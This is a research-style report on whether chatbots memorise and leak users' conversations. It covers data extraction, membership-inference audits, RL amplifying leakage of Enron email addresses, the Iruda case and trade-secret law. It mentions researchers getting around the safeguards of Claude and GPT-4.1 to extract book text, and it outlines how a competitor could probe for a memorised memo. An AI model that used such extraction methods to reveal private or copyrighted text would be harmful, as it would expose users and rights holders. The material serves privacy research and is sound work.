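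Barbero and colleagues argue that tests based on matching characters miss at least 90% of what can be extracted. They compared meaning instead, using an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In one case, a model reproduced an arithmetic question with different answer options. The copy scored 0.70 for matching characters, below the usual threshold of 0.9, but 0.99 for similarity of meaning. The 90% estimate comes from fine-tuning data, so it can't simply be applied to the 0.5% figure for RL prompts. Similarity of meaning is also a poor test for details such as the supplier's price, because it could count a passage with the wrong price as a match.

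The researchers also showed that leaked questions can be valuable as a collection. They trained a model by RL on 57,000 maths questions, had it generate new questions, and used 57,000 of these to train a fresh copy of the base model. On four maths tests, this copy did about as well as the model trained on the real questions. A competitor might therefore recover much of the training value of a company's prompts without obtaining any particular customer's memo.

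This method requires control of the chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Anyone who runs an open model has that control, but users of a commercial chatbot normally don't. Barbero and colleagues think it may be possible to imitate the template on a closed model, but they tested only open models.

### Detecting a prompt without extracting it

Liu and colleagues developed an audit to detect whether a developer used a given prompt in RL. It samples several answers from the trained model and from the checkpoint saved just before RL, then compares how often the answers are correct and measures how much their probabilities have changed.

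The audit reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84 on models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights that were trained on competition maths problems. Standard attacks, which look for a fixed answer that the model has learned, scored 0.50 to 0.65. The audit identified 7% to 15% of the training prompts when limited to one false alarm per 1,000 prompts outside the training data.

The audit worked best on problems the model was still learning to solve, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.94. It was close to guessing on problems the model always solved both before and after RL. Current models already summarise short memos well, so RL on the engineer's memo might leave little trace. But the audit wouldn't work on summaries anyway, because it needs a program that can check whether an answer is correct. It also needs the model's weights, the earlier checkpoint and, for the best results, known examples of similar training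 prompts, none of which a customer of a commercial chatbot has.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested membership inference on real conversations. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, whose training data is public, and matched the wording of training texts with that of similar texts from outside the data. These are the average AUCs across the attacks:

| Data and training stage | Average AUC |
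|---|---|
| WildChat, supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| WildChat, DPO | 0.50 |
| Competition maths, RLVR | 0.63 |
| School maths, RLVR | 0.70 |

The most effective attacks reached 0.90 on the school maths problems. This is higher than for fine-tuning, but Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of data rather than to RL. School maths problems used in an earlier, non-RL stage were just as easy to detect.

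An audit designed for RL did no better. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the audit, Self-Critique, and tested it by mixing known problems into RL training data. On OLMo 2, with more carefully matched data, Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing.

The DPO result seems to conflict with the high memorisation that Pappu and colleagues found with IPO. But they trained only on a few thousand similar examples, whereas the WildChat examples appeared about once each in a large, varied dataset. Direct preference learning seems much riskier when the dataset is small and narrow, as it might be for a model tailored to one company.

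### Learning from users' reactions

Several newer methods learn from how users react to an answer. Their risks depend mainly on whether the reaction changes a score or ends up in the text that the model learns to write.

Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages only to train their reward model, with four-level labels that each convey at most two bits. The reward model then guided online DPO, in which a model writes new answers during training and learns from pairs of them. Text from the original conversation can appear in the model's targets only if one of those new answers repeats it. This method closely resembles the reward-model experiment by Pappu and colleagues, except that the final step trains on pairs of answers instead of using an ordinary policy gradient.

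Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, but one of its two versions uses the user's feedback to create new written targets. When a user asks for an improvement, the revised answer becomes the preferred one in DPO. They found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, rising to 83% after the fifth turn. If the engineer asks for the summary to use the supplier's new price and types the figure, the rewritten summary will probably contain that price, which then becomes part of a training target. A thumbs down would have shown that the engineer was dissatisfied without adding the new price.

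The method also gives the model a description of the user compiled from earlier conversations, so a detail from one chat could appear in the rewritten answer to another. Jin and colleagues filtered the rewrites for quality, which greatly affected performance, but they didn't test whether the trained model had memorised anything about the users.

Both teams trained better models when the same amount of data came from more people. In one comparison, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10. This gives developers a practical reason to take a little data from each of many people, which also makes any one person's details appear less often.

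A company could also train on the user's own correction. If the engineer edits the summary before sending it, the edited version is an obvious choice for the preferred answer. The model is then trained directly to produce the user's words, as in supervised fine-tuning, even if the company calls this learning from feedback.

Frequent updates, such as those Cursor makes every few hours, could raise or lower the risk. A model that trains on each new conversation once has less chance to memorise it than a model that makes 70 passes over a fixed set. But text that people paste repeatedly can appear in many updates. If the model starts to write a private detail unprompted and users keep the result, later updates could reinforce that behaviour. Frequent releases also let outsiders compare successive versions of a model. Liu and colleagues found such comparisons useful, although they had access to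 the models' weights and not just their answers.

### How the variants compare

This ranking orders the five methods from the highest to the lowest likely risk that a model will memorise the user's text. It draws on both the experiments and how each method works, because nobody has compared all five on the same data.

| Use of the conversation | Text the model learns to write | Closest evidence |
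|---|---|---|
| User's correction as the preferred answer | The user's own words | No direct test, but direct fine-tuning memorised 17.6% of code examples |
| Direct preference learning on recorded or rewritten answers | Answers that may quote the user | 18% to 20% of code examples, but 0.6% of planted paths |
| Live RL on the answer the user saw | That answer, if the user reacts well | No published memorisation test |
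| Ordinary RL with the conversation as a prompt | The model's new answers | Under 1% of prompts, with some exact copies from an open model |
| Training a reward model only | None of the conversation | 0.9% of code examples and no planted paths |

The order of the last two rows is based on how the methods work, because Pappu and colleagues tested prompts and reward-model data differently. Their reward-model experiment also used the same prompts in RL, so the 0.9% doesn't isolate the reward model's effect. The live RL row is the least certain. Live RL reinforces a recorded answer, as direct preference learning does, but that answer is usually one small part of a very large batch.

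Researchers have yet to test most of these methods on real users' conversations at the scale of a leading commercial model. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, found little research on how memorisation passes through RL. The audits have mostly used maths problems, and *LaRA* (2026), which looks for signs of RL training in a model's internal layers, used only 30 training problems per model. The largest model in the extraction experiments described here is Gemini Pro, which Google released in 2023. None of those experiments covers long confidential documents or coding agents that read a customer's files for hours and receive one reward at the end.

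A low memorisation rate could still affect many people. If a company trained on a million conversations and its model memorised 0.5% of them, that would be 5,000 conversations.

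## Can later training bring back private text that a model had stopped showing?

A model can store a text in its weights and still fail to produce it when prompted. In several experiments, further training on other data made such text, including real email addresses and long passages from novels, easier to extract. Later training can also gradually erase memorised text. A company therefore can't judge the risks of pretraining, fine-tuning and RL separately.

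### Absent text and hidden text

If a test fails to extract the engineer's access key from a model, the result doesn't show whether the model has stored the key. If the weights contain nothing about the key, later training on other data can't bring it back, because the key is a random string and no other text contains information about it. But the model may have stored the key and give it a high probability only after a particular passage, such as the start of the memo. Later training could then change which prompts lead to the key.

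In *Uncovering Latent Memories*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024) followed passages through 10,000 steps of pretraining in Pythia 1B. They chose passages that the model had apparently seen only once, prompted it with 32 tokens, and counted the edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the original. Each passage's count rose and fell between checkpoints, with no overall trend. Some passages that the model couldn't reproduce at step 10,000 later came back almost word for word, though it hadn't seen them again. Adding random noise to the weights from step 10,000 also brought these passages out, which suggests that the model had already stored them.

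However, the paper's three example passages are a Creative Commons licence notice, an automatic message from a software help channel and a blog's disclaimer. Wording like this is common on the web, and Duan and colleagues searched for repeats only within the stretch of training they studied. The model had probably been trained on similar text many times before that, which wouldn't be true of the engineer's memo.

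The training text a model can reproduce also differs from what it usually reproduces. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the two in three open models whose training data is public. When they prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of training documents, 0.14% to 0.52% of the outputs were at least 50 tokens long and matched training text in full. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the figure was at most 0.03%. With no prompt, the models usually reproduced about as much training text as they did from document openings, but most of it was licences, code and templates.

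Developers made one of these models by training another of them on a further 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of which came from a Danish collection. The extra training only modestly reduced long copies of the original data, perhaps because the other third of the tokens came from that data.

### How much survives reinforcement learning?

Pappu and colleagues tested whether RL erases what a model memorised during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1 on their Python examples, then ran RL with a reward model and prompts that didn't include those examples. Of the 319 ordinary examples the model had memorised, 43% to 47% remained memorised after RL, and the strength of the KL penalty made little difference.

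The strength of the penalty made much more difference to the planted file paths. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of completions. After RL, the rate was still 54.8% with a strong penalty, but 46.8% with a weaker one and 12.6% with the weakest.

The model lost more than half of the memorised examples of ordinary code, which doesn't support the statement in Pappu and colleagues' abstract that memorised examples remain memorised "in the majority of cases". *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* nevertheless repeats that memorised data "persists with high frequency" after RLHF.

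The lost examples may not have left the weights. The researchers checked only greedy output, so repeated sampling might have recovered some of them.

### Harmless questions and real email addresses

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah found that RL can make a model leak more of the private text it has memorized. The 12.6% figure therefore doesn't mean that RL with little or no KL penalty cleans a model of private text. They trained three chat models by RL, with no KL penalty, on 1,052 factual questions, none of which involved email addresses. An answer scored 1 if it contained the correct fact, 0.1 if it didn't and 0 if it was empty.

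Before and after this training, the researchers gave each model the names of 200 people from the Enron emails and asked for their email addresses. They had excluded addresses in any of six common formats, such as firstname.surname, because a model could guess those. They worded the request in several ways and sampled repeatedly. Recall here is the share of addresses that a model got exactly right within ten tries. They also asked each model to list any Enron addresses it could, without giving it any names.

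| Model | Recall of the 200 addresses | Real addresses listed without a name | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

The number of addresses rose from 31 to 74 for DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models. For Qwen3-8B it rose from one to ten, a much larger relative increase but from a very low starting count.

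The models weren't just producing more addresses of every kind. The researchers invented 100 people with unusual Enron addresses, and recall of these stayed at zero throughout training. In DeepSeek-V3.1's open-ended lists, the share of addresses that were real hardly changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%. That model's refusal rate also stayed the same, so fewer refusals can't explain its increase. Scores on a general knowledge test showed no lasting decline, although the test had only 60 questions and would have missed a small decline.

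The likely explanation is that rewarding a model for recalling obscure facts makes other stored facts easier to recall too. An earlier paper from the same group, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), found that RL on one set of facts helped Qwen3 models recall different facts that they had previously failed to produce. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar improvement, but also found that before RL, the model could usually recall the same facts when given 256 tries per question.

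So RL may mainly reduce the number of tries needed. If a model has a 1% chance of giving an address on each try, asking ten times gives about a 10% chance of seeing it, and asking 256 times gives a 92% chance. A determined attacker who could check each answer might have found the address before RL. For everyone else, needing fewer tries makes a private detail much more likely to appear.

The increase in recall may be smaller in practice than these figures suggest. Zhang and Mireshghallah report the checkpoint at which recall peaked, which a developer might not release. They used one collection of emails and one kind of personal data, and a KL penalty might have limited the effect. They also describe the training questions as free of personal information, but their printed example asks for a named person's birthday. Training a model to supply personal facts about named people is fairly similar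 to the test task of supplying their email addresses. RL on mathematics or code might have less effect, but they didn't make that comparison.

This focus on facts may also explain why the result differs from that of Pappu and colleagues, who rewarded good code. A weak KL penalty leaves a model free to change, but whether it loses or recovers memorised text probably depends on which outputs are rewarded. No independent team appears to have published an attempt to replicate the email result, successful or not.

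### Recall or a good guess?

Many supposed leaks of personal data may be guesses. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this on models trained on web pages in many languages. For each email address or phone number (the target), they measured how much of it already appeared in the prompt. The score is roughly the length of the longest string of characters that the prompt and the target share, divided by the target's length.

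A model with 13 billion weights completed 1.08% of the email addresses in its training data when prompted with the text that preceded each one. The overlap between the prompt and the address averaged 0.90 for the addresses it completed and 0.50 for the ones it missed. The success rate was close to zero for addresses with an overlap below 0.5. Many of the phone numbers it completed correctly followed a nearly identical number in the prompt, such as a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

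When the overlap was high, the model was about as successful with addresses from outside its training data, which it can't have memorised. Luo and colleagues found the same link between overlap and success in an older model, GPT-J, tested on the Enron emails.

This criticism weakens the email result but doesn't overturn it. Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that their open-ended lists avoid the problem because the prompt contains no names. But a model that has learned the names of Enron's executives from news reports could work out their addresses from the company's usual format. The test with 200 names is stronger evidence, since the researchers had removed the most guessable addresses.

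Even there, some guessing is possible, because an address can depart from the six excluded formats and still resemble its owner's name. The invented addresses, by contrast, used name fragments and numbers that nobody could guess. They would have made a better comparison if they had followed the same irregular patterns as the real addresses. Measuring the overlap for each of the 200 would also have helped.

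Luo and colleagues studied models straight after pretraining and left later training stages for future work, so their results can't show what RL does to larger chat models. Their criticism also doesn't apply to the engineer's access key, because a model can't guess a random string from the client's name or the firm's email format.

### Novels by other authors

Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect on copyrighted books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Haruki Murakami's novels, training them to write out passages from plot summaries. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other authors' books and sampled 100 answers for each passage. Their main measure was the share of a book's words that the models reproduced in matching runs of at least five words, excluding phrases already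 in the summary.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% across 81 books and never copied more than 26 words in a row. In the tests on other authors' books, the fine-tuned models averaged 48.5%. Runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the matching text, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. The models reproduced much more of some books. Runs of at least 50 words from the fine-tuned GPT-4o covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

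To test whether the models were recovering stored text or just learning to write more like novelists, the researchers varied the fine-tuning data. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as Murakami's. Computer-generated stories had little effect and produced almost no long copies. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best on text that resembles the pretraining data, because it restores access to what the model stored during pretraining.

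Meta published versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after it trained the model to follow instructions, so the model can be compared at each stage. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book by the same measure. The instruction-trained version reproduced only 10.5% to 24.5%, but fine-tuning on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Most of the text had therefore remained in the weights while the model appeared to have lost it.

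Private chats are probably much harder to revive than popular books. The researchers found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's popularity and how much of it the models reproduced, and the engineer's memo isn't repeated across the web as a popular book is. Their method also requires a description of the passage, so an outsider would need some idea of what the memo contains.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through services that OpenAI and Google offer to customers. Their experiment suggests that a customer building an ordinary writing tool could bring back memorised text after the company has finished testing the model, so the company could miss the risk.

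### Training on other people's data

A company that regularly adds new chats to its training data could also make older chats easier to extract. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned several models on it. They paused training at regular intervals and prompted each model with 25,000 random snippets from the web.

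Some addresses didn't appear when the researchers first tested the model after training it on them, but did at a later checkpoint. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments. Models also stopped producing some addresses and later produced them again.

The trigger was usually later text that contained the same names. The researchers took 177 addresses that had emerged in this way, removed text with matching names from the latest stretch of training, and repeated that stretch. All but ten stopped appearing. In a separate test on four addresses, they replaced the later training data with other text. The addresses still emerged in about 36% of the runs, so the effect depended on which text came next, not just on further training.

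Guessing may partly explain this result too, because training on more addresses with the same first name also makes a model better at guessing them. Still, the result suggests that other users' chats about the engineer's client could make the client's contact details easier to extract. Those chats would be much less likely to make the access key easier to extract, because they wouldn't normally contain parts of it.

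### What this means for the engineer's memo

If a company used the memo once in pretraining, later training that doesn't include it could make its contents easier to extract, but only if the model had stored them, which may be uncommon. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, argues that exact copying poses no significant risk for pretraining text that appeared fewer than four times. By contrast, the Enron emails and the best-known novels have been online for years in many copies. Nobody has yet shown that RL can bring back a private conversation that appeared only once in pretraining.

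The details most at risk are therefore those that recur across many chats, such as the client's email signature or a configuration file containing the key. A company might find that its model doesn't reveal them after pretraining. It might then use RL to train the model to answer factual questions and find no change in its refusals or general ability. In the experiment on Enron addresses, those two checks would have missed most of the increase in recall.

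Borkar and colleagues recommend that privacy tests cover data from the model's whole training history, not just the latest stage. For the memo, that means testing the finished model for the client's details and the key even if the company used the chat only in pretraining. The tests should sample many answers instead of a single greedy one. If the company has tried to delete the memo from a trained model, a clean result still doesn't prove that the memo is gone.

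## Has text from users' conversations ever leaked out of a trained model?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a chatbot memorising one user's private conversation and repeating it to another user. The closest case is Iruda (also known as Lee Luda), a South Korean chatbot that repeated people's private messages to strangers in 2020 and 2021, but it took those messages from a database.

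### Iruda

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched the chatbot Iruda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Iruda played a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Scatter Lab had built it from messages that people had submitted to two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love. Science of Love analysed a couple's messages from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, to estimate how fond the partners were of each other.

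Some users soon said that names and banks were appearing in Iruda's replies, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reported that the chatbot gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab replied that it had removed phone numbers and addresses, but admitted that its filter had missed some names.

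South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without trying to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Scatter Lab had also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reported that, according to the regulator, the chatbot "was programmed to select and speak" one of these messages.

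So the trained model helped to choose a reply, but a real person had written it. Iruda could repeat a message exactly even if it appeared only once in the data, and Scatter Lab could have stopped this by deleting the message from the database. Neither is true of text memorised in a model's weights. The case is good evidence of what can happen when a company lets a chatbot retrieve other people's raw messages, but it is weak evidence of what a modern chatbot remembers from training.

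Scatter Lab used messages from 600,000 users, but the published accounts don't say how many people's details appeared in Iruda's replies. Those affected could also include users' partners, who wrote half of each conversation and, as a lawyer told Yonhap, had not consented.

Scatter Lab exposed some messages more directly, in public files on GitHub that anyone could read without using the chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, the files included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, with 22 first names and 34 locations, as Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The regulator fined the company in 2021, and a Seoul court awarded users damages in June 2025, a judgment Scatter Lab has appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

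### Cases that people mistake for leaks

In 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company then banned such tools. The employees disclosed the code to OpenAI, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT output it to anyone else, although people often cite the incident as a case of ChatGPT leaking secrets.

Amazon's case is more suggestive. In January 2023, *Business Insider* reported that an Amazon lawyer had told employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT, because the lawyer had seen answers that closely resembled internal material. Amazon didn't publish the answers, so outsiders can't check the resemblance. ChatGPT was also only about two months old, which left little time to train a new version on anything employees had typed. The answers may have drawn on public documents, or resembled Amazon's material because many programmers solve the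 same problem in the same way.

Short matches are especially weak evidence. When Cooper and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 32B with the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, it produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.8% of similar passages outside that data. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be good guessing. To test the lawyer's suspicion properly, Amazon would have needed to compare the suspect documents with similar internal ones that no employee had pasted into ChatGPT.

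Text that a model invents can be convincing enough to be mistaken for a leak. In 2025, a security researcher sent long audio files to OpenAI for transcription and got back fluent answers on unrelated subjects, including a financial analysis of an obscure company in Kazakhstan. The researcher reported to OpenAI that the system seemed to be showing other users' answers. OpenAI explained that a bug had cut the audio down to an empty query, so the model was making up text from a random starting point.

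That explanation doesn't rule out memorisation, because models sometimes reproduce training text without a prompt. But the researcher also found that most of the financial figures were suspiciously round and didn't match public records, and withdrew the claim. The model much more likely invented the answer than memorised it, although a real answer to another user could also have contained wrong figures.

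Even when a chatbot reveals correct private information, that information may not come from users' chats. The technology site *Futurism* gave xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, and it returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) discusses this as a problem of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details. Nothing in the reported results suggests that Grok learned the addresses from conversations.

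### What researchers have extracted from commercial chatbots

Researchers have extracted training text from commercial models, but the text they could identify was already public. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output passages from its training data, the longest slightly over 4,000 characters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extracting books from production language models* that the earlier team counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens exactly matched a collection of text that developers had probably used for pretraining. A private conversation wouldn't be in that collection, so this test would have missed one if ChatGPT had output it.

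Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
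| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but a direct request worked on Gemini and Grok. All four models are now well over a year old.

We can infer little from these results about a memo that a model saw once. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised, and most of their experiments still recovered no more than 10% of the book. They failed with *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel, on all four models. They also had the opening of each book and a complete copy to check the output against, while someone looking for the engineer's memo would usually have neither.

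But a model can memorise a text that isn't widely copied on the web. Liu and colleagues searched more than 8 trillion tokens of web text for the book passages that their fine-tuned models had reproduced. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words weren't there. Nearly all the books were in well-known pirated collections, so the models had probably trained on complete copies, though outsiders don't know how many times each developer trained on them. A contract template that employees paste into hundreds of private chats could be at similar risk, even if it has never been on a public website.

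Very little research has been done on extracting conversations from trained models. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of extraction from task bots, which are chatbots built for particular jobs such as making bookings. It argues that these models don't memorise the earlier conversation given as input, because training only teaches them to produce the output. That supports masking users' turns during fine-tuning. But masking doesn't guarantee protection in every kind of training, since Barbero and colleagues found exact copies of RL prompts in the output of an open model.

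### Who could extract the engineer's memo?

A stranger using an ordinary chatbot is least able to extract the memo. Even if the model would continue it correctly after the first paragraph, the stranger doesn't know that paragraph. The stranger might also fail to recognise a leak, because the supplier's real price would look invented if it appeared in a sample purchasing memo written by the chatbot.

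A competitor who has an old draft of the memo could do much better, because a long piece of the original can be an effective prompt. A commercial chatbot normally doesn't show the probability of each token, so the competitor would have to ask many times and look for details that recur. A recurring price might be real or just a guess the model often makes. An access key is easier to confirm, because the competitor can try it on the server. The competitor could also pay to fine-tune the model, as Liu and colleagues did, which may make memorised text easier to recover.

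Someone who downloads a model's weights isn't restricted by the provider's filters or usage limits and can calculate the exact probability the model assigns to a piece of text. The developer also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Meta and DeepSeek both train on chats by default and have released models with open weights, though this doesn't show that those models were trained on chats.

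Exact probabilities are most useful to someone who already has the text. Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some book passages even though its chance of writing them could be as low as about 1 in 10²⁷. Nobody could extract a passage that unlikely by repeated sampling. This kind of test might help the engineer prove that a company had trained on the memo, but it wouldn't help a competitor learn what the memo said.

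The provider doesn't need to extract anything, because it has the logs. It could also test properly for leaks by comparing the conversations it trained on with similar ones from users who had opted out, though some of those users might object even to that use of their chats.

### Could a leak go unnoticed?

The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that obvious leaks are rare. Iruda's users noticed private details within three weeks, and ChatGPT has far more users. If ChatGPT often gave people strangers' phone numbers or working access keys, someone would probably have documented it.

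This is much weaker evidence about occasional or subtle leaks. The person who receives a private detail usually can't tell that it's real, and the person it belongs to never sees the answer. Even if the engineer's client discovered that a competitor knew the price, many explanations would be more likely than a chatbot leak.

Providers could look for leaks themselves, but they publish few tests on users' data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with three provincial regulators, says that OpenAI gave investigators the results of internal evaluations of its privacy measures. The investigators also tested ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024. The tests they list include creating an account, exporting data and checking how ChatGPT decides who is a public figure, but they list no attempt to extract users' conversations.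 They examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced.

A copyright lawsuit suggests that OpenAI may have tools that could detect such leaks. In July 2026, *The New York Times* and other publishers asked a judge to sanction the company. They accused it of hiding for two years that it could search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If they are right, OpenAI could probably search new answers for passages from other users' conversations in a similar way.

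### Easier ways to get the same conversations

For most attackers, a stored copy of the memo is a better target than a trained model, because they don't have to guess which details are real.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. Earlier, in July 2024, an engineer discovered that ChatGPT's Mac app was saving conversations unencrypted on users' computers, as Morris (2024) reported in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*. That flaw was less serious than an open database, because an attacker would first need access to the computer.

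Users also publish conversations by accident. In the summer of 2025, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. The users had created links to them and ticked a box that made them discoverable, but some apparently hadn't understood what this meant. OpenAI then removed the option. If the engineer had shared the summary with a colleague this way, anyone searching for the client's name might have found it.

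OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, according to a 404 Media investigation summarised in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of ChatGPT's memory of the user, which sometimes indicates roughly where the person lives.

OpenAI first runs the chats through a model that removes personal information, but warns in its documentation that the model can miss unusual identifiers. A reviewer would probably still see the supplier's price. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

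Courts can require companies to keep conversations and hand them over. The publishers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. *OpenAI's big privacy problem* (Mink, 2025) reported that a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to retain millions of conversations, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September. While it lasted, the engineer could have deleted the memo from ChatGPT without removing it from OpenAI's servers.

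The publishers also asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, which OpenAI negotiated down to 20 million. OpenAI says it offered to search the sample for chats that might contain text from *Times* articles and hand over only those, but the *Times* refused. The newspaper has a legal duty not to publish the conversations outside the court process, but if the engineer's memo were in the sample, the publishers' lawyers and experts could still see it.

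OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with so many passages blacked out that the court reportedly called it unusable, according to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). In the same report, the publishers say that before the lawsuit began, OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million de-identified conversations to study possible copyright infringement. In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of their articles was lawful, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

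## What happens to trade secrets and copyrighted work in conversations?

A firm can lose valuable information to a language model even if the model never repeats a sentence from the firm's documents. The firm can also lose legal protection for a trade secret as soon as someone pastes it into a chatbot, whatever kind of training follows.

### Text, facts and know-how

Suppose the engineer later asks the chatbot why a metal part keeps cracking as it cools. After several poor suggestions, the engineer explains that the firm prevents cracks in similar parts by pausing the cooling halfway. The firm found this out through years of trials. It now has three kinds of proprietary information in its chats:

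| What could leak | Example | Can copyright protect it? | Can trade-secret law protect it? | Would a verbatim test find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The memo's sentences | Yes | Yes, if their content is secret | Yes |
| A fact | The supplier's price | No | Yes, if secret | Only if the wording around it matches |
| Know-how | Pausing the cooling | No | Yes, if secret | No |

Distillation can pass on know-how without any of the original wording. A teacher model that reads the engineer's conversation might write a new explanation of why parts crack and recommend a pause. If the company trains a student model on that explanation, the student may recommend a pause to a competitor with the same problem, even though the engineer's own words were never a training target.

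RL can have a similar effect. A model might suggest pausing the cooling without any help, say in one answer out of 200, whereas it would be very unlikely to guess a random access key. If a reward model has learned from engineers' reactions that pausing the cooling works, practice answers that suggest it will score higher, and training will make the suggestion more common. The firm then no longer has exclusive knowledge of which of many familiar ideas is the right one.

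Barbero and colleagues showed that much of a dataset's value can be transferred in this way. They had a trained OLMo 2 model generate about 930,000 examples resembling its fine-tuning data, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on them. On six of eight tests, the new model beat a model trained on the real data or came within a point of it. It did much worse on one test of following precise instructions, scoring 50% against 66%. The researchers found almost no copied text when they searched for it by matching characters.

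The skills in that experiment were general, such as school mathematics, and the researchers cleaned the examples with Gemini 2.5, which may have improved them. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model can learn one customer's method from a few chats. Researchers could test this by training two models, one with the chats and one without, and comparing how often each suggests the pause.

### Does pasting a secret into a chatbot end its protection?

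Under US law, information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known or easy to find out by proper means, has economic value because others don't know it, and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that pricing strategies and manufacturing processes can both qualify. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets nearly the same test. It requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep the information secret, and it excludes information that people who normally deal with that kind of information already know or can easily get.

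Neither law requires absolute secrecy. A firm can share a formula with a supplier under a confidentiality agreement and keep its trade secret protection. For chatbots, the question is whether the AI company has a similar duty of confidentiality.

The closest ruling so far is *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, decided in January 2026 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, accused OpenAI of taking "protocols and frameworks" she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. The court dismissed the claim, finding that she had described no measures to keep her ideas secret and had lost any trade-secret right by disclosing them to a company with no duty to protect them.

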